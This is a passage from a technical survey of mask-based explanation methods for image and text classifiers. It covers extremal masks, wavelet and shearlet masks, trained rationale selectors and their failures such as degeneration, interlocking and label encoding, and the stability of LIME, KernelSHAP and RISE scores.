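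MaRC combines the preservation and deletion games, so its mask is optimised to cover all the evidence for a class, not just enough of it. For texts, Brinner and Zarrieß also add noise to the masked inputs and randomly set 5 per cent of the mask entries to 0 or 1 at each step. They found that momentum, which carries part of each optimisation step over into the next, was essential for avoiding local optima.

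An experiment used MaRC to explain a BERT model's predictions on film reviews and compared the masks with passages that people had marked as evidence. MaRC scored 0.163 for matching whole passages, against 0.125 for the next best method, which hides five tokens at a time. It scored 0.473 for matching individual words, against 0.436. Shapley value sampling, which adds words in random orders and averages the effect of each, did better than MaRC on sufficiency (−0.015 against 0.028, where lower is better) and comprehensiveness (0.728 against 0.518).

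When Brinner and Zarrieß removed the reward for large widths, the passage score fell to 0.091 but comprehensiveness rose slightly, to 0.535. Removing the deletion game lowered comprehensiveness to 0.304. So the wide influence made the masks look more like human evidence, while the deletion game helped them capture what the model used. Brinner and Zarrieß also chose MaRC's settings by how coherent the explanations looked, which would favour agreement with people.

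On 500 ImageNet images, MaRC had the best sufficiency on both networks tested, but several methods had better comprehensiveness. On ResNet-101, its sufficiency was 0.196 (lower is better), a negligible lead over the 0.197 of Grad-CAM, a much faster method that uses the network's internal activations. MaRC takes about a minute to compute a mask for an image and two to three minutes for a review.

### A single closed outline

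Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Extremal Contours*, go further and replace the grid of mask entries with one closed curve. The curve has a centre and a radius that varies with the angle θ:

r(θ) = r₀ + a sum of K waves around the circle

Each wave needs two numbers, one for its height and one for its position. With two coordinates for the centre and one for r₀, that makes 2K + 3 numbers, or 13 for the K = 5 they used. A pixel at distance ρ from the centre gets the mask entry

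m = sigmoid(τ·(r(θ) − ρ))

which is near 1 inside the curve and near 0 outside. (The paper prints the opposite sign, which would keep the outside.) The sharpness τ rises from 1 to 100 during the run. The soft edge at the start gives the optimiser a gradient over most of the image, and the mask is nearly binary by the end.

The objective again combines preservation and deletion, but it compares the network's internal representations of the images instead of class probabilities. The image with only the region kept should have a representation close to the original's, and the image with the region blurred should not. The outline therefore shows what the network's representation depends on, which may include evidence for several classes. Two penalties discourage a large area and a wavy edge. The area penalty's weight is 1/(1 − s), up to a limit of 5, where s is the similarity between the kept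 and original representations. The weight is 2 at a similarity of 0.5 and 5 from 0.8 upwards, so the optimiser shrinks the region mainly after the region preserves the representation.

With so few parameters, the mask cannot form the swirls and sharp shapes that can fool a network, and the result seems to depend less on where the optimisation starts. In a demonstration with nine starting positions spread across an image, all nine outlines ended around the same object, with small differences at the edge. Karimzadeh and colleagues add that starting near the object makes the optimisation less likely to settle in a local optimum, particularly for irregular shapes.

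They compared the outlines with smooth masks on 100 images from each of two datasets, measuring the share of each mask that fell inside the object people had marked. On COCO, whose images often contain several objects, the outlines scored 0.602 against the smooth masks' 0.514 on a ResNet-50, and 0.652 against 0.538 on DINO, a network trained without labels. On ImageNet, the outlines scored higher on DINO (0.814 against 0.758) but lower on the ResNet-50 (0.779 against 0.806).

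There is only weak evidence that the outline shows what the network used, rather than just matching an object. In the main results, the outline has a faithfulness score of 0.045 on DINO, the best of the five methods. But the appendix gives −0.033 for the same test, with a confidence interval from −0.118 to 0.051. On the ResNet-50, smooth masks scored higher than the outline, at 0.091 against 0.050.

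The outline can't have a hole, and a straight line from the centre to any point in the region must stay inside it. The outline therefore includes background around deeply curved objects and fits long, thin ones badly, even when Karimzadeh and colleagues optimise several outlines together. Optimising an outline doesn't save time, because every step still runs the whole network. A run took 8.6 seconds, compared with 6.1 for a smooth mask.

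### Masks on wavelets and shearlets

A mask can also act on patterns instead of locations. A row of four pixels with values 9, 7, 3 and 5 has an average of 6. The left pair averages 2 above that and the right pair 2 below. The first pixel is 1 above its pair's average in the left pair and 1 below it in the right pair. The numbers 6, 2, 1 and −1 therefore describe the row completely, and are its coefficients in the simplest wavelet system, the Haar wavelets. Setting the last two to zero gives 8, 8, 4, 4, which keeps the step in the middle and removes the fine detail.

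*Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) describes CartoonX, a method whose mask has one entry per wavelet coefficient. CartoonX replaces hidden coefficients with random noise that has the same mean and spread as the coefficients at that scale. It minimises distortion plus a penalty on the mask's size, as Macdonald and colleagues do for pixels. To display the result, CartoonX multiplies the mask by the coefficients of a grey version of the image and converts the product back into pixels (*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions*, 2021).

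The result is a simplified picture that needs to be read differently from a pixel mask. A few coefficients can cover a large smooth area, while edges and textures need many. A blurred area may therefore remain because keeping it adds little to the penalty, whereas detail remains only if removing it would change the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty. For a photograph classified as a sports car, CartoonX blurred the dogs and a second car but kept the sports car's detail.

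With this kind of grouping, a mask needs to keep fewer entries, though it has just as many in total because an image has as many wavelet coefficients as pixels. On 100 ImageNet images, CartoonX reached lower distortion than pixel masks when both kept the same small share of coefficients. In side-by-side examples, its explanations also changed less as the penalty weight varied. It took 45 seconds per image, compared with 34 for a pixel mask.

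*Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) introduces ShearletX, which replaces CartoonX's wavelets with shearlets, long, thin patterns that describe an edge with fewer coefficients. ShearletX also penalises the total brightness of the displayed picture, which removes smooth areas that CartoonX would keep because they need few coefficients. Shearlets overlap heavily, so a 256 × 256 image needs 49 mask entries per pixel position, or about 3.2 million in total. A run took 54 seconds, compared with 12 for a smooth pixel mask and 8 for the same method with wavelets.

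Kolek and colleagues prove that, for an idealised continuous image, masking shearlet coefficients can't create an edge, even though a mask with that many free entries might be expected to draw false patterns. An edge shows up as coefficients that shrink only slowly at finer scales. Multiplying coefficients by mask values between 0 and 1 can make them shrink faster but never more slowly, so a smooth place stays smooth. The proof covers only the displayed picture. During optimisation, the network receives that picture with noise in the hidden coefficients, and the noise can contain edges.

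On 500 ImageNet images, they counted edge pixels that appeared in the displayed explanation but not in the original image. Smooth pixel masks added almost none, ShearletX added moderately more, and pixel masks without a smoothness constraint added far more. But ShearletX did better than smooth masks on the ratio of class probability to image information, a measure that Uendes and colleagues later used.

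### When a group mixes relevant and irrelevant features

One of Kolek and colleagues' photographs shows a child playing a harp. The strings and the child overlap, so a smooth mask that keeps the harp also keeps the child, and a viewer can't tell whether the prediction depends on both. ShearletX separated the strings from the child, and the network still recognised the harp. A mask over regions would have the same problem as the smooth mask, because no choice of whole regions removes the child and leaves the strings.

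Such a merger can change the result of the search. In the four-feature model, the output is 0.9 if C is present or if A and B are both present. Suppose one region contains A and C, and the other contains B and D. Keeping only the first region gives 0.9 and keeping only the second gives 0.1, so {A,C} is the only minimal answer. Removing regions one at a time always ends at {A,C}, whereas removing single features ended at {C} or {A,B}, depending on the order.

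The answer is now stable, but it includes A, which is unnecessary when C is present. The method also can't find the alternative explanation {A,B}, because A and B are in different regions. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness don't reveal either problem, since {A,C} scores perfectly on both. Grouping also doesn't always make the answer stable. If the regions are {A,B} and {C,D}, either one is enough, so the result depends on the order again.

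Grouping features is more misleading when the features in a region have opposing effects. If one feature adds 3 to the class score and another subtracts 3, hiding the whole region leaves the score unchanged, so both features look irrelevant, even though hiding either one alone would change the score by 3.

*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measured how stable LIME explanations of scanned documents were across repeated runs, using different ways of dividing the documents into regions. The choice of division affected stability more than any other setting. Quickshift, which groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour, gave the least stable rankings, with an average correlation of 0.432 between runs. Regions that followed the document's blocks gave more stable rankings, but cutting them into finer grids reduced stability because more regions need more samples. Large regions that follow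 the input's structure therefore make explanations more repeatable, but they can't show which line of a text block mattered.

WaFR, the method in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026), ranks parts of an image by importance and examines only some of them in fine detail. It first hides each of 16 large squares in turn. It splits a square into four if hiding it changes the model's output by more than a quarter of the largest change at that level, and repeats this down to squares 8 pixels wide. For an image 8,192 pixels on a side, following a single square at each level takes at most 49 runs of the model, whereas hiding every 8-pixel-wide square in turn would take about a million. WaFR uses a further 127 runs with random masks to rank the parts that the search left unsplit.

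In artificial scenes with one small target, WaFR's top-ranked pixel lay inside the target at least 99.5 per cent of the time at every image size up to 8,192 pixels. Methods that enlarge their regions along with the image fell to 7 per cent or less. RISE, given about as many runs as WaFR, fell from 98 per cent at 512 pixels to 25 per cent at 8,192. On real tissue images with marked tumours, WaFR's rate was only 52 to 64 per cent.

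The search saves fewer runs when the evidence is spread out. At 8,192 pixels, the average number of runs rose from 201 with one target to 772 with 16. The search also assumes that a square can be left whole if hiding it barely changes the output. Danese and colleagues acknowledge that redundant or interacting evidence breaks this assumption. If A and B lie in one large square and C and D in another, hiding either square leaves the output at 0.9, so the search splits neither.

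## Networks trained to produce masks

GMASK took about 43 seconds to explain one pair of texts, so a thousand pairs would take about 12 hours. A selector is a network that avoids this delay by outputting a mask in one forward pass. Developers train the selector once on a whole dataset, usually together with a second network, called a predictor, that receives only the masked input. The two networks adapt to each other during training, and this causes most of the known failures of selectors.

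### The rationale framework

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, introduced this design for texts and called the selected words a rationale. One of their tasks was to predict how many stars a reviewer gave a beer for its appearance. For a review x with true rating y, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a mask m has the cost

cost(m) = (predictor(m·x) − y)² + λ₁·Σmᵢ + λ₂·Σ|mᵢ − mᵢ₋₁|

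The squared error measures how well the predictor can recover the rating from the kept words alone. The λ₁ term penalises the number of words kept. The λ₂ term penalises each switch between keeping and hiding words, so it favours phrases over scattered words. In a ten-word review, keeping words 3, 4 and 5 gives a penalty of 3λ₁ + 2λ₂, while keeping words 2, 5 and 8 gives 3λ₁ + 6λ₂.

The selector outputs a keep-probability for each word. Training minimises the average loss over masks drawn from these probabilities, using the score-function estimator for the selector's gradient. The training data contain only reviews and ratings, with no examples of correct rationales.

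Lei and colleagues tested the selections on 994 reviews in which people had labelled each sentence by topic. For appearance, the selector kept 14 per cent of the words, and 96.3 per cent of these were in sentences about appearance. An attention model, which ranks words by weights it computes internally, reached 80.6 per cent. For smell, the selector reached 95.1 per cent and the attention model 88.4 per cent. For palate, the figures were 80.2 and 65.3 per cent.

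Hidden words can still affect the prediction, even though the predictor never receives them. The selector reads the whole review, and its choice of which words to show can carry information about the words it hides.

### Degeneration

The test on beer reviews counted any word in the right sentence as correct, even a full stop, and a predictor can learn to rely on full stops. Suppose there are 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, all containing full stops and commas. Early in training, the selector chooses almost at random and happens to keep a full stop in 60 of the positive reviews and 40 of the negative ones, and a comma in the rest. A review whose selection is a full stop now has a 60 per cent chance of being positive, even though punctuation has nothing to do with sentiment in the original reviews.

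Once the predictor has learned this, keeping the full stop in a positive review gives a loss of 0.51 (−log 0.6), and keeping the comma gives 0.92. Training therefore pushes the selector towards full stops for positive reviews and commas for negative ones. This makes the pattern more reliable and strengthens the predictor's use of it, a process called degeneration. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) give a real example in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, which they say they cherry-picked. From a positive review of a beer's appearance, the selector kept only one full stop, and the predictor correctly answered "positive".

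Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, proposed adding a third network, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the words the selector left out. If L is the predictor's loss and Lᶜ the complement predictor's loss, the selector pays a penalty of

max(0, L − Lᶜ + h)

The penalty disappears only when the complement predictor does worse than the predictor by at least the margin h. A selector that keeps a full stop and leaves words like "gorgeous" or "murky" to the complement predictor is therefore penalised. In effect, the complement predictor adds the deletion objective to the preservation objective.

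Yu and colleagues also tried a label-aware selector, which first predicts the label from the full review and then uses it to choose words. They expected this to raise accuracy but worsen degeneration. The table shows results for beer appearance. The first two columns come from full reviews, with 10 per cent of the words selected and precision measured against human annotations. The last two columns come from a harder dataset containing only the sentences about appearance.

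| Method | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Accuracy from selected words (%) | Accuracy from the other words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' method | 82.1 | 86.1 | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| The same, with complement predictor | 83.5 | 86.5 | 82.9 | 73.2 |
| Label-aware selector | 87.1 | 68.4 | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| The same, with complement predictor | 86.2 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 73.6 |

The label-aware selector had the highest accuracy and the lowest precision. The words it left out predicted the label almost as well as the words it selected, which means that much of the evidence was still in the discarded text. The complement predictor largely corrected this but lowered accuracy by one to two points. It helped much less with the original method, where degeneration was milder.

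Human readers confirmed the improvement. When they read only the words that the label-aware selector with its complement predictor left out, they judged the text insufficient to tell the sentiment in 54.0 per cent of cases, compared with 43.5 per cent for the original method.

### Interlocking

Training can also settle on evidence that is real but weak. The predictor learns only from what the selector passes to it, so it may perform badly when the selector first passes it stronger evidence. The selector then returns to its earlier choice. Yu and colleagues (2021) named this problem "interlocking" in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*.

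*Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization for Text Classification* (2022) summarises their mathematical account, in which the loss is a concave function of the selector when the predictor is always at its best response. To see why this causes trouble, suppose the selector keeps strong evidence in some reviews and weak evidence in the others, and the predictor can specialise in only one kind. A predictor that specialises in strong evidence has a loss of 0.1 on strong evidence and 0.9 on weak. One that specialises in weak evidence has a loss of 0.3 on weak evidence and 0.8 on strong.

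| Share of reviews with strong evidence | Loss if specialised in strong | Loss if specialised in weak | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Each specialisation gives a straight line, and the lower of the two lines at each point forms a concave curve that is highest in the middle. A selector that shows only weak evidence has a loss of 0.30, and showing strong evidence in a tenth of the reviews raises it to 0.35. Gradient descent reaches the best solution only if the selector starts by showing strong evidence in more than about 46 per cent of reviews.

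Yu and colleagues' remedy, A2R, adds a predictor that receives every word, weighted by the same selector scores that determine which words the ordinary predictor receives. Strong evidence always has some influence on the weighted predictor, so the selector gets a gradient towards selecting it even when the ordinary predictor has never received it. Training also penalises differences between the two predictions. *Interlock-Free Multi-Aspect Rationalization* objects that A2R is not guaranteed to avoid interlocking and needs a tuned parameter to balance the two predictors.

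*Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning* (Ruggeri and Signorelli, 2024) introduces GenSPP, which trains the selector and predictor separately and uses a genetic search to find good selectors. In the example above, a search that compared whole selectors, each with its own predictor, would find losses of 0.30 and 0.10 and choose the one with the lower loss without passing through the worse mixtures in between. GenSPP outperformed several recent competitors on one synthetic and one real benchmark.

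### When the mask carries the answer

Better optimisation cures interlocking, but it can make label encoding worse, because a mask that encodes the label can be the best solution to the training objective. Yu and colleagues described the simplest case in 2019, counting it as a form of degeneration. The selector keeps only the first word of a positive review and only the last word of a negative one:

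| Review | Label | What the predictor receives | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The acting was superb tonight | Positive | The \_ \_ \_ \_ | Positive |
| The acting was dreadful tonight | Negative | \_ \_ \_ \_ tonight | Negative |

Both reviews contain "The" and "tonight", so neither word indicates the sentiment. The predictor is right every time using only the position of the visible word, and the size and continuity penalties are small because the mask keeps only one word. But the words that determine the sentiment, "superb" and "dreadful", never reach the predictor. The selector has classified the review itself and encoded its answer in the position of the word it leaves visible.

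Jethani and colleagues prove that this is a general problem with training the two networks together. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under a size penalty keeps at most one feature. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so the position of a single pixel can distinguish 784 cases, more than enough for ten digits. When they trained L2X to keep one pixel per image, its predictor identified the digit with 96.0 per cent accuracy. If the label is uncertain, different masks can encode different class probabilities.

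A related failure is that masks can omit features that determine which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a patient with chest pain. If the patient's level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, heart imaging is the best guide to their risk. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can show the predictor the heart imaging when troponin is abnormal and the X-ray when it is normal. The predictor can then infer the troponin result from which of the two it receives, so the mask omits troponin even though it matters for every patient.

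### REAL-X

Jethani and colleagues' method, REAL-X, prevents the predictor from learning such codes by training it on random masks, which keep each feature with probability ½ regardless of the input. The selector then learns to choose features that help this predictor, but the predictor never trains on the selector's choices.

In the two film reviews, a random mask keeps only the first word with probability 1/32, whether the review is positive or negative. The predictor therefore learns to give each label a probability of 0.5 when given only "The", for a loss of 0.69. If the selector keeps only "superb", the size penalty is the same but the loss is close to zero, so the code no longer gives the selector an advantage.

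They also introduced EVAL-X, a separate network trained on random masks in the same way, to check selections from any method. For digits, they chose the sparsest setting of each method whose own accuracy was within 5 points of the accuracy of a network given the full image. BASE-X is a control that trains both networks together but otherwise uses REAL-X's gradient estimator and size penalty.

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor (%) | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same selections (%) |
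|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

L2X's selections were almost useless to a network that had not learned the code, since guessing would be right about 10 per cent of the time. The comparison favours REAL-X somewhat because its predictor and EVAL-X have the same training objective. EVAL-X was also trained on random masks, which keep about 392 pixels and almost never just one, so L2X's single pixels were unlike its training inputs. But the value of one pixel does not contain enough information to identify a digit 96 per cent of the time, so L2X must have encoded the answer in its selections. The gap between BASE-X and REAL-X is good evidence that the difference comes from how the predictor is trained.

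On three synthetic datasets where one feature determines which others matter, REAL-X selected that feature every time, while the other methods did so in 24 to 62 per cent of cases. REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features than INVASE did. On one of the datasets, 10.7 per cent of REAL-X's selections were irrelevant, compared with 1.3 per cent of INVASE's.

For chest X-rays, the task was to recognise an enlarged heart. L2X's own predictor was 75.0 per cent accurate, but EVAL-X was 54.0 per cent accurate on the same selections, which is close to guessing. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, ahead of BASE-X (2.29), INVASE (2.85) and L2X (3.57).

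### Correlations created by the selector

Degeneration starts from a correlation that need not exist in the data. Liu and colleagues state that a pattern T can be independent of the label Y in the dataset, so that P(Y|T) = P(Y), but become correlated with Y once a selector g controls when it appears, so that P(Y|T, g) ≠ P(Y). Because the selector creates this correlation, cleaning the data cannot prevent it.

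Liu and colleagues tested how easily a predictor picks up such correlations. They trained a selector only to keep about 10 per cent of each beer review, with no incentive to keep useful words, and then trained a predictor on the selections. For aroma, this predictor's accuracy on the training reviews was about 95 per cent, close to that of a predictor trained on full reviews. When they gave the same selections to the full-review predictor, its accuracy was only about 58 per cent. They conclude that the selections contained little sentiment and that the predictor trained on them had learned meaningless patterns.

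The second figure probably understates how much sentiment the selections contained, because the full-review predictor had never been trained on such fragments. In Yu and colleagues' 2019 tests, a classifier trained on a random 10 per cent of the words reached 65.7 per cent accuracy on beer appearance. Memorisation may also account for some of the 95 per cent, since the predictor did much worse on new reviews. Training accuracy guides the selector, but high accuracy doesn't show that the selector found real evidence.

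Liu and colleagues' remedy, A2I, adds an attacker network that selects words to make the predictor give the wrong answer. If the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker learns to select full stops from negative reviews. Training the predictor to give both classes equal probability on the attacker's selections then removes the false association.

The attacker could also pick genuine evidence, such as a compliment in a mostly negative review. Suppose the compliment appears equally often in positive and negative reviews. The selector's examples train the predictor to give a probability of 1 that the review is positive, and the attacker's examples train it to give 0.5, so it learns to give 0.75. If the compliment is more common in positive reviews, the probability is higher. The predictor can therefore still use genuine evidence, although it may be less confident.

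Adding A2I to Lei and colleagues' method improved agreement with human annotations in all nine tests on beer reviews. F1, which combines precision and recall, rose by 0.9 to 9.0 points in these tests, and from 33.5 to 47.1 for hotel service. Each text experiment used only one random seed, so the smaller gains may be noise. The attacker's success rate fell to around 50 per cent, which suggests more directly that the predictor no longer relied on patterns the attacker could exploit.

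### Selecting what the network responds to

Training a selector to improve the prediction does little to make it find all the evidence. Suppose a review contains two enthusiastic sentences, each of which adds 3 to the log-odds of a positive rating. The loss is 0.69 with neither sentence, 0.05 with one and 0.002 with both, so the gradient towards including the second is tiny. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, measured this effect on beer reviews by replacing part of the human-marked evidence with random words from the same review. Once more than about 60 per cent of the evidence was in place, adding the rest barely improved the prediction.

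Their method, N2R, trains the selector to maximise the length (norm) of the vector that the predictor's encoder computes from the selected words. The idea comes from work on detecting unfamiliar inputs. A network's weights respond strongly to the kinds of input it has learned to use and weakly to others, so a long vector suggests that the network can use the selected words. In the beer reviews, the norm kept rising as more evidence was restored, and fastest when most of it was already back.

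| Training objective for the selector | Beer appearance, F1 | Beer aroma, F1 | Hotel service, F1 | Hotel cleanliness, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss | 66.5 | 65.8 | 46.8 | 35.6 |
| Prediction loss, with A2I | 67.1 | 67.6 | 47.1 | 36.5 |
| Norm (N2R) | 72.7 | 68.7 | 48.6 | 39.8 |
| Norm and prediction loss | 75.2 | 71.3 | 49.5 | 40.4 |

The results are averages over five random seeds. Combining the prediction loss with the norm worked best, probably because the loss gives a strong gradient early in training and the norm gives one later. The norm measures how strongly the network responds, but not which class the response supports. A complaint in a positive review could produce a large norm, so it is better to interpret N2R's selections as what the network can use than as the reasons for a particular prediction.

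### Selectors built from language models

Stronger networks can make selectors worse. Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* that, for beer aroma, Lei and colleagues' method had an F1 of 44.9 with a three-layer recurrent network but only 32.0 with BERT. In 48 per cent of the test reviews, BERT's prediction was correct even though its selection covered at most a fifth of the human-marked words and at least 30 per cent of the selection was punctuation and words such as prepositions and articles.

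Yuan and colleagues argue that every layer of BERT mixes information between words, so that by the last layer the words' vectors are so similar that a selector can hardly tell relevant words from irrelevant ones. Their method, PLMR, uses the first seven of BERT's twelve layers as the selector and the remaining five as the predictor. It discards irrelevant words in two stages, and during training it also compares predictions from the selected words with predictions from the full text.

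When it selected 10 per cent of the words, PLMR had an F1 of 64.0 on aroma, compared with 49.1 for the best earlier BERT method. Removing the comparison to the full text lowered the score only to 59.5, so most of the gain came from the changes to the selector.

### One model that classifies and explains

*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (Brinner and Zarrieß, 2025) introduces the rationalized transformer predictor (RTP), a single network that takes the full text as input and outputs both class probabilities and a mask for each class, without a separate predictor. Like MaRC, it gives every word a weight and a width, so that neighbouring words tend to share mask values.

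To train its masks, RTP blends each text with padding to make two versions, one that keeps what the mask marks and one that removes it, and runs both through the same network. A mask scores better if the kept part still gives the right class and the remainder no longer does. Because the blending is continuous, the masks can be trained with ordinary backpropagation, which avoids the noisy gradients that come from sampling masks. The classifier learns only from full texts, so it has no opportunity to learn to read the class from the pattern of the mask. The mask objective still affects the classifier indirectly, because the class and mask outputs share most of their weights.

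The table shows results on film reviews. MaRC, Shapley value sampling and L2E-MaRC all explain the same ordinary classifier, while each of the other methods explains its own. L2E-MaRC is a network trained to imitate MaRC's masks. Lei and colleagues designed the two-player method, and the three-player method adds the complement predictor.

| Method | Classification F1 | Agreement with people, word F1 | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
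|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.965 | 0.404 | 0.036 | 0.478 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.965 | 0.390 | −0.029 | 0.827 |
| L2E-MaRC | 0.965 | 0.460 | −0.016 | 0.652 |
| Two-player | 0.930 | 0.449 | −0.024 | 0.210 |
| Three-player | 0.955 | 0.422 | 0.003 | 0.354 |
| RTP | 0.975 | 0.466 | −0.029 | 0.851 |

RTP did best or tied for best on every measure. On a harder dataset of scientific abstracts, it again led on comprehensiveness (0.697, against 0.587 for Shapley value sampling), but its sufficiency of 0.088 was worse than MaRC's 0.040. RTP classified as well as the ordinary classifier on both datasets, whereas the two- and three-player methods lost accuracy. A2R, the remedy for interlocking, did poorly on the abstracts, with a classification F1 of 0.654. A version with added noise scored 0.618 (Storek and colleagues, 2023, *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*).

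Sufficiency and comprehensiveness depend on the classifier as well as the mask, so RTP's lead over MaRC may partly reflect a classifier that is easier to explain. L2E-MaRC offers a fairer comparison with MaRC because both explain the same classifier.

### Selectors and masks fitted to one input

L2E-MaRC learned only from MaRC's masks, yet it beat MaRC on sufficiency, comprehensiveness and word-level agreement with people. Brinner and Zarrieß's explanation is that a search on a single text can fit quirks of that text, such as an irrelevant phrase that happens to shift the output. These quirks differ from text to text, so a network trained on many masks mostly learns what the masks have in common. L2E-MaRC was worse at marking whole passages, scoring 0.126 against MaRC's 0.181.

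A trained selector is also much faster. RTP needs one forward pass per explanation, while MaRC and Shapley value sampling need hundreds. But training takes more computation, because RTP requires an extra pass through the model at each step and more passes through the data. The extra training is worthwhile for a service that explains every prediction, but not for someone investigating a single decision.

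A trained selector that keeps the highest-scoring words always gives the same mask for the same input, but training it again can produce a different selector. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with N2R, the standard method's F1 on beer aroma had a standard deviation of 10.4 points across five seeds, compared with 1.1 for N2R.

The largest difference is what a mask explains. A mask fitted to one input explains a fixed model, and the search tests it against that model's own output. In Lei and colleagues' framework, the selector and predictor both learn from the true labels, so the mask indicates which words predict the label in the data. At best it also explains the predictor, but it doesn't explain how the selector selects words.

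In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, Formby, Wang and Smith (2026) train one classifier on both masked and complete photographs so that they can compare its predictions on the two. On ImageNet, it was 68.0 per cent accurate with masks and 69.8 per cent without, compared with 70.2 per cent for an ordinary classifier. If the two predictions for an image agree, Formby and colleagues treat the kept region as sufficient. If they differ, something outside the region influenced the prediction from the complete image. The paper warns that the masks do not describe everything that contributed to a decision. The mask network and classifier also train together, and none of the five experiments tests the masks on a separately trained classifier, so the masks could still be encoding the label.

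To explain an existing model, a developer can train a selector against it while keeping the model's weights fixed. This prevents the model from learning a code, but Jethani and colleagues, like Hase and colleagues, object that the model's outputs on unfamiliar masked inputs are unreliable. REAL-X can instead train its predictor to reproduce the model's answers from randomly masked inputs. Its masks show which features let this second network infer the model's answer, but the original model may use different features.

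## Whether the same mask comes out again

A trained selector always gives the same mask for the same input. Methods that fit a mask to one input often draw random numbers along the way, so a second run can mark different features. Whether this is a fault depends on what the user expects to stay the same. Researchers use the word "stability" for at least four properties:

- **Rerun stability:** the same method, model and input give the same mask when only the random seed changes.
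- **Input stability:** a slightly changed input gives a similar mask.
- **Stability under addition:** the prediction stays the same when an analyst restores some of the hidden features.
- **Retraining stability:** a second model, trained on the same data with a new seed, gives the same mask.

A mask can have one of these properties without the others. In the four-feature model, {C} is stable under addition because no extra feature lowers the output, but a second run may return {A,B} instead. A procedure that marks the top left corner of every photograph returns the same mask on every run, but its masks don't explain the network's predictions.

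### Disagreement without error

Even a perfect optimiser can return different masks on different runs, because {C} and {A,B} are both minimal sufficient subsets. Fixing the mask's size at two features doesn't prevent this, because four of the six pairs reach the maximum output. If the optimiser breaks ties at random, two runs have a one in four chance of returning the same pair.

A size penalty breaks the tie in favour of {C}, but when two masks score almost equally, a tiny change to the input can still change which one is best. In the altered model, where C alone gives 0.7 and A and B together give 0.9, a penalty of 0.2 per feature gives {C} and {A,B} the same objective value. The best mask is then {C} if a tiny change to the input raises C's output to 0.71, and {A,B} if it lowers the output to 0.69.

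*The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) mentions an earlier proposal by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola to define input stability as Lipschitz continuity, under which the explanation changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. When inputs vary smoothly, a binary mask can't satisfy this unless it never changes, because its entries can only jump between 0 and 1.

After retraining, the masks ought to differ if the two models really work differently, as when one has learned to rely on C and the other on A and B. But they may also differ because, as Hase and colleagues argued, a model's output on unfamiliar masked inputs depends on its random seed. Testing each model on the other's mask can tell us more. If each model's prediction stays the same, both models can use either set of features, and the search probably just settled on different ones.

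### How LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE score features

LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE run the model on many random masks and compute a score for every feature, rather than searching for a best mask. The analyst then keeps the features with the highest scores.

RISE has the simplest rule. A feature's score is the model's average output over the random masks that keep that feature. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, draw N binary masks on a coarse grid, enlarge them smoothly to the size of the image, and shift each by a random number of pixels. They then estimate the score of pixel i as

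scoreᵢ = (1 / (E[Mᵢ]·N)) · Σ f(masked input) · Mᵢ

where Mᵢ is the pixel's mask value and the sum runs over the N masks.

LIME and KernelSHAP fit a linear formula to the same kind of data:

f(masked input) ≈ φ₀ + Σ mᵢ·φᵢ

The coefficient φᵢ is feature i's score. LIME gives more weight to masks that leave the input close to the original, and usually fits the formula with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero. KernelSHAP weights the masks so that, with enough of them, the coefficients equal the features' Shapley values, which average each feature's effect over all orders of adding the features.

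The table gives the scores for the four-feature model with unlimited samples. RISE keeps each feature with probability ½, and the LIME column uses the same masks with equal weights and no penalty.

| Feature | RISE | LIME, simplified | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| D | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

D is irrelevant but has a RISE score of 0.60 because that is the average output over all masks, so only differences between RISE scores are meaningful. All three methods rank C first and D last, so an analyst who keeps the top two features gets {A,C} or {B,C}. Neither set is minimal, and no cut-off gives {A,B}. With enough samples, averaging over masks makes the scores repeatable, but it merges two separate explanations into one ranking.

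With few samples, the ranking itself changes between runs. The true difference between the RISE scores of A and D is 0.10. With 100 random masks, the standard error of the estimated difference is also about 0.10, so the irrelevant D outranks A in roughly one run in six. With 400 masks, it does so in about one run in 43.

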